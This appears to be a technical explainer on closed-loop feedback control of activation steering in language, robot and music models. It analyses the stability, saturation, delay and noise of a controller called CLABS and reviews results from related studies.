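In the one-number model, the next level is φ s(t) + (1 − φ) b + g u(t), where u(t) is 1 if the program steers and 0 if it doesn't. On average u(t) equals p(t), so the formula for p(t) can take its place. Subtracting the result from s*, and writing s(t) as s* − e(t), gives the next error:

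e(t+1) = a e(t) − gκ_i ē(t) + N

a = φ − gκ_p

N = (1 − φ)(s* − b) − g p₀

Without feedback, a share φ of the error survives to the next token. The proportional term removes gκ_p of it and leaves a. N is the error that each new token adds, because the text tends to return to its unsteered level b, minus the effect of the steering that p₀ supplies regardless. The running average follows from the new error:

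ē(t+1) = (1 − β) ē(t) + β e(t+1)

In this example, φ = 0.8 and g = 0.3 as before, with b = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.3. The setpoint is 0.75 and β = 0.2, as in CLABS. Without feedback, the program steers 30% of tokens at random and the level averages 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.55. The error is therefore 0.2, and N is 0.04. The next table shows the average error after feedback starts from this state.

| Gains | Error at the first six tokens | Final error | Share of open-loop error |
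|---|---|---|---|
| κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0 | 0.200, 0.140, 0.110, 0.095, 0.088, 0.084 | 0.080 | 40% |
| κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 (CLABS) | 0.200, 0.138, 0.105, 0.088, 0.080, 0.076 | 0.071 | 36% |
| κ_p = 1, κ_i = 5 | 0.200, 0.080, 0.008, −0.016, −0.011, 0.003 | 0.020 | 10% |

With κ_i = 5, the level overshoots the setpoint at the fourth token. The error then rises to 0.024 before it settles at 0.020, so the oscillation dies out.

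### Which gains are stable

The loop is stable if any departure from the final values shrinks. To check this, look for departures that change by the same factor λ at every token. Substituting this pattern into the two equations gives:

λ² − (a + 1 − β − βgκ_i) λ + (1 − β) a = 0

The loop is stable if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. A standard test for quadratics requires the left-hand side to be positive at λ = 1 and at λ = −1, and the last term to be smaller than 1 in size. Eshraghi and colleagues show that the loop passes whenever

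0 ≤ a < 1 and gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

The second inequality is the requirement at λ = −1. If it fails, the integral correction is so strong that the error changes sign and grows at each token. A longer memory (smaller β) allows a stronger correction but makes the controller slower to react.

With CLABS's gains, a is 0.5 and gκ_i is 0.06, far below the limit of 13.5. The two values of λ are 0.77 and 0.52, both positive, so the loop settles without oscillating. With κ_i = 5, they become a complex pair of magnitude 0.63, so the error oscillates with a period of nine or ten tokens and the swings shrink by 37% at each token.

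Setting κ_i to 0 and κ_p to 7 gives a = −1.3. Each departure is followed by one that is 30% larger and has the opposite sign, so the loop is unstable. The swings can't grow forever because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. The steering probability ends up alternating between almost zero and a high value of roughly 0.75 to 0.95.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. With κ_i = 0, it allows κ_p up to 2.7, but the example is stable up to 6. Between these values, the error changes sign at every token but still decays. Eshraghi and colleagues exclude this range to keep the condition simple and to stop the proportional term from reversing the error.

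### Why some error remains

Setting each quantity equal to its next value gives the steady-state error:

e = N / (1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i))

An ordinary integral term sums all past errors, so it stops changing only when the error is zero. CLABS instead uses a running average that loses a fifth of its value at every token and gains a fifth of the current error, so it stops changing when it equals the error, even if the error isn't zero. From then on, the integral term acts like extra proportional gain, which is why κ_p and κ_i appear in the formula only as a sum. Raising κ_i reduces the error but never removes it. In the example, 1.4% of the open-loop error would remain even at the stability limit.

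The formula also assumes that p₀ stays fixed, which lets a controller reduce the error by steering more often. In the example, CLABS's gains raise the share of steered tokens from 30% to 39%. In their experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues instead readjusted p₀ for each gain setting to keep that share constant, which changes N.

The theorem addresses the risk of runaway oscillation, but it can't explain why CLABS did better than random steering at equal budgets, because every push has the same effect in the one-number model.

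### Saturation

A controller saturates when it reaches the limit of what it can do. In the earlier example where the sad text turned to football, steering every token held the level at only 0.5. With a setpoint of 0.75, an error of 0.25 would remain no matter how high the gains were.

An ordinary integral term would keep adding this error, so its sum would reach 25 after 100 tokens. If the story then returned to the funeral and the controller steered every token until the sum was back to zero, the steering would last about 35 tokens and the level would climb towards 1.6, more than twice the setpoint. Engineers call this integral windup. CLABS largely avoids it because its running average can't exceed the largest past error and fades within a few tokens.

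*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) provides an example of saturation in real text. Its controller tries to hold the text's average surprise at a target by adjusting how many of the most probable tokens the model may choose from, rather than by steering activations. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. After each token, the controller compares the surprise with the target and adjusts the limit for the next choice, which amounts to an integral term without a leak.

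On GPT-2, with texts of 200 tokens, the controller kept the text's surprise close to the target when the target was below about five. Higher targets had little further effect because the controller can only remove improbable tokens, and surprise is around five when it removes none. Within its range, the method avoided two failures that Basu and colleagues observed with fixed settings. Restrictive settings made the text increasingly repetitive as it grew, and permissive ones made it increasingly incoherent.

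Mirostat shows that a token loop can hold a property of text near a chosen value. Its target, surprise, is unusually easy to control because the program can calculate it exactly for every token and change it directly through the choice of words, whereas a controller for sadness can do neither.

### Delay

CLABS takes its reading just before it decides whether to steer, so the reading is up to date. The uncertainty-based gates that Eshraghi and colleagues used for comparison have to rely on the previous token's prediction, because the current token's prediction isn't available until the model has passed the steered layer.

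Delay lowers the gain at which a loop becomes unstable. In the example with κ_i = 0, the limit on κ_p is 6 when readings arrive on time, 3.3 when they are one token late and about 0.94 when they are ten tokens late. With a ten-token delay, even CLABS's proportional gain of 1 would therefore produce growing swings, each lasting about 28 tokens, because the controller would still be adding sadness in response to a cheerful passage that had already ended.

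The text itself can also cause a delay. A push may change one word but affect the mood only several tokens later, when the main point of the sentence appears. The one-number model has no such lag, since each push has its largest effect at the next token.

### Noisy readings

Readings fluctuate even when the mood of the text is steady. Tossing a coin for each token adds more noise, with a variance of at most g²/4. In the example, the standard deviation of this added noise is at most 0.15.

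Moderate feedback reduces the effect of such disturbances. If κ_i is zero, the error's variance settles at 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of a single disturbance. This factor is 2.8 without feedback and 1.3 with κ_p = 1, but it rises to 3.6 with κ_p = 5.5 because the controller then overcorrects repeatedly after each disturbance.

These figures assume that the disturbances really change the level. If the reading is wrong, the controller responds to an error that doesn't exist and moves the true level away from its target. In the example, random reading errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 move the true level by about 0.035 with κ_p = 1 and by 0.21 with κ_p = 5, so at the higher gain the controller adds more variation to the text than there was in the reading.

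### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only while the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. With CLABS's gains, this condition holds for a band of readings about one standard deviation wide. If the readings followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the calibration texts, fewer than two in five would fall in this band, even if it were centred on their average. The stability guarantee would then not apply most of the time. Eshraghi and colleagues state that they claim no guarantee for the full decoding process.

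No one seems to have measured φ and g for a steered language model. Eshraghi and colleagues say an operator could use estimates of both to check any choice of gains, but they report no estimates for Gemma or Llama. Vitenko measured how much of a push carries over through the cache and found that little does, but this isn't enough to determine φ because a push also carries over through the text.

Random steering would provide suitable data. Since the coin flips don't depend on the text, the average difference between readings after steered tokens and readings after unsteered ones estimates g. The relation between successive readings then estimates φ. If φ were 0.1 and g were 0.3, a would be −0.2 with CLABS's proportional gain. This would violate the theorem's condition, although the loop would still be stable.

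The effect of steering may also not be proportional to its strength. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steered models towards predicting a long time horizon at gradually increasing strengths. The probability of that prediction followed an S-shaped logistic curve almost exactly in 468 fits. On such a curve, a small increase in strength has about 13 times as much effect at a probability of 50% as at 2%. A controller that varies the strength could therefore be too weak at one probability and overshoot at another. CLABS avoids this particular problem because its strength is fixed.

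The linear model also can't represent self-sustaining behaviour, such as the refusals that Zhu and Zhu produced or text stuck in a loop. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) studied such loops in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. The longer a model had been repeating itself, the harder it was for random sampling to break the loop, up to a limit.

Farid tried three remedies for loops in GPT-2's output: raising the sampling temperature (which makes improbable tokens more likely) when a loop begins, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and adjusting the temperature through feedback. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the loop being stored in the context, while the controllers act on the randomness of the next choice. Feedback still found a workable range of temperatures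 without a search, so it may save an operator some tuning.

Feedback can produce still more complicated behaviour. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines a steered model with half a billion parameters that receives its own averaged prediction as its next input. The model reads the same prompt and one further vector at every step, whereas in ordinary generation it would read a growing text. The possibility of such behaviour is a reason to test a controller on long outputs and not rely on a linear calculation alone.

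Published controllers often lack even that calculation. *COMPASS* (2025) describes a PID loop that adjusts a model's attention during generation to keep its statements closer to the supplied context. The paper reports preliminary reductions of 2.8 to 5.8% in the hallucination rate and leaves stability guarantees to future work.

### Robots that reach too high

CTRL-STEER, the method in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, addresses overcorrection and oscillation in models that control robot arms. When researchers steered an arm upwards at a fixed strength, it lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of a microwave. A controller can reduce the steering strength when the arm has to place the mug inside.

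The experiments mainly use OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and steer ten selected neurons associated with motion. Fixed steering sets these neurons to a constant value. CTRL-STEER sets them with a PID controller, with gains of 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0 and an output limited to between 0 and 20. A second controller learns from trial and error, with rewards for both steering and completing the task. It starts from the PID controller's outputs and needs separate training for each task.

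On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the unsteered arm succeeded 71.4% of the time. Fixed steering at strength 20 reduced this to 27.4% when the aim was to change height and under 2% when it was to change speed. With PID control, success was 71.0% for height and 72.5% for speed, but the controller seems to have preserved success largely by having little effect. The arm's average speed across the four groups of tasks was 14.3 cm/s, compared with 14.2 without steering and a target of 30, and its average height hardly changed either. Weaker fixed steering preserved success about as well, at 71 to 72% with strength 10 for height and 5 for speed.

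It is also unclear how strongly the controller steered. If speed was measured in centimetres per second, an error of 15 and a gain of 4 would immediately take the strength to its limit of 20, the setting at which fixed steering failed, so the controller presumably used other units.

The results on BridgeData V2, a second set of tasks, are more encouraging. The height measure in the table combines how far above a threshold the arm was and how long it stayed there.

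| Method | Height measure | Success, steering height | Average speed | Success, steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.2 | 40% | 16.9 cm/s | 40% |
| Fixed strength 20 | 48.0 | 12.5% | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID | 47.3 | 46% | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 48.1 | 47.6% | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

PID control changed height nearly as much as fixed steering did, and speed about a quarter as much, without fixed steering's loss of success. The table doesn't include a weaker fixed strength, so part of this advantage may again come from gentler steering. The experiments didn't count oscillations, and the targets were above anything the unsteered arm reached. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the controller settles near a setpoint.

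The argument for steering less at a critical moment also applies to text, but the simulator's exact readings aren't available there. OpenVLA also starts fresh from the current observation at every step. Steering at one step can affect later steps only by moving the arm or the objects around it, so steered cache entries can't accumulate across steps as they might in a long answer.

### Music and the sparsity threshold

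The music model in *Closing the Loop* generates a piece event by event, so it resembles a language model more closely. The researchers steered the pitch and length of notes through a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 128 most active of its 4,096 features at each step. Steering below a threshold strength has no effect, because the added features don't make the top 128 and the autoencoder discards them. When the researchers raised the strength gradually on a preset schedule, nothing happened at first and then the full effect appeared at once.

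Temporal PID measures the average activity of the 32 features most closely linked to the goal. Its setpoint rises smoothly over 64 steps. While the features remain inactive, the persistent error makes the integral term grow until the steering passes the threshold. For pitch, the three gains are 1.0, 0.05 and 0.01, and the steering strength can't exceed 3. To prevent windup, the program keeps the accumulated error between −10 and 10.

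In a run with a setpoint of 2, the steering strength overshot briefly as it passed the threshold and then settled at about 1.15. With the proportional term alone, it averaged 0.66, which the researchers consider too weak. Adding the integral term raised the average to 1.14, and adding the derivative term raised it to 1.16.

However, the integral term can't have removed the steady-state error. The cap on accumulated error limits what it can add to the strength to at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. At a settled strength of 1.15, the proportional term must supply the other 0.65, so the error was still about a third of the setpoint. The integral term added a nearly constant 0.5, which a preset schedule could also provide.

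The next table gives the results for raising pitch and lengthening notes. Quality loss measures how far the music departs from the training collection in pitch variety, use of scales, and rhythm.

| Method | Pitch (semitones) | Quality loss | Note length (ticks) | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8 | 1.73 | 8.0 | 3.05 |
| Fixed strength 3 | 72.3 | 0.64 | 22.2 | 2.84 |
| Fixed strength 1 | – | – | 21.2 | 2.89 |
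| Temporal PID | 72.7 | 0.45 | 18.9 | 8.45 |

The controller matched fixed steering on pitch with 62% less strength on average. A separate measure of distance from real music was also 5% lower. The quality scores are too noisy to tell the two methods apart. In other tests in the same paper, the controller's standard settings produced losses from 0.07 to 3.54.

The controller did worse than fixed steering on note length. Fixed steering at strength 1, about the controller's average, lengthened notes more and did much less damage. Updating the controller's strength only every 4, 8 or 16 steps didn't help, so rapid changes in strength weren't the cause. The researchers attribute part of the damage to how the integral term varies the strength over a piece.

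When the setpoint's initial rise took 16 steps instead of 64, the error accumulated quickly, quality loss reached 10.17, and pitch rose less. Halving or doubling the proportional or integral gain had little effect on the final pitch, which stayed between 72.8 and 75.1 semitones.

The clearest overshoot came when the researchers raised the pitch of low-pitched pieces and then tried to bring it back down. In the last part of the music, unsteered pieces had an average pitch of 57.7 semitones. When the controller pushed the pitch down, the average fell to 50.2, well below the unsteered level. When the researchers only stopped steering, the average stayed at 68.9, evidently because high notes led to more high notes.

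A controller for text could face the same choice after making a story too sad. Ordinary steering vectors have no top-128 rule, so even a weak push changes the activations, and the integral term has no such threshold to overcome. But a behaviour such as refusal may have its own threshold, and if the controller keeps strengthening the push until the model refuses, the refusal could be hard to reverse.
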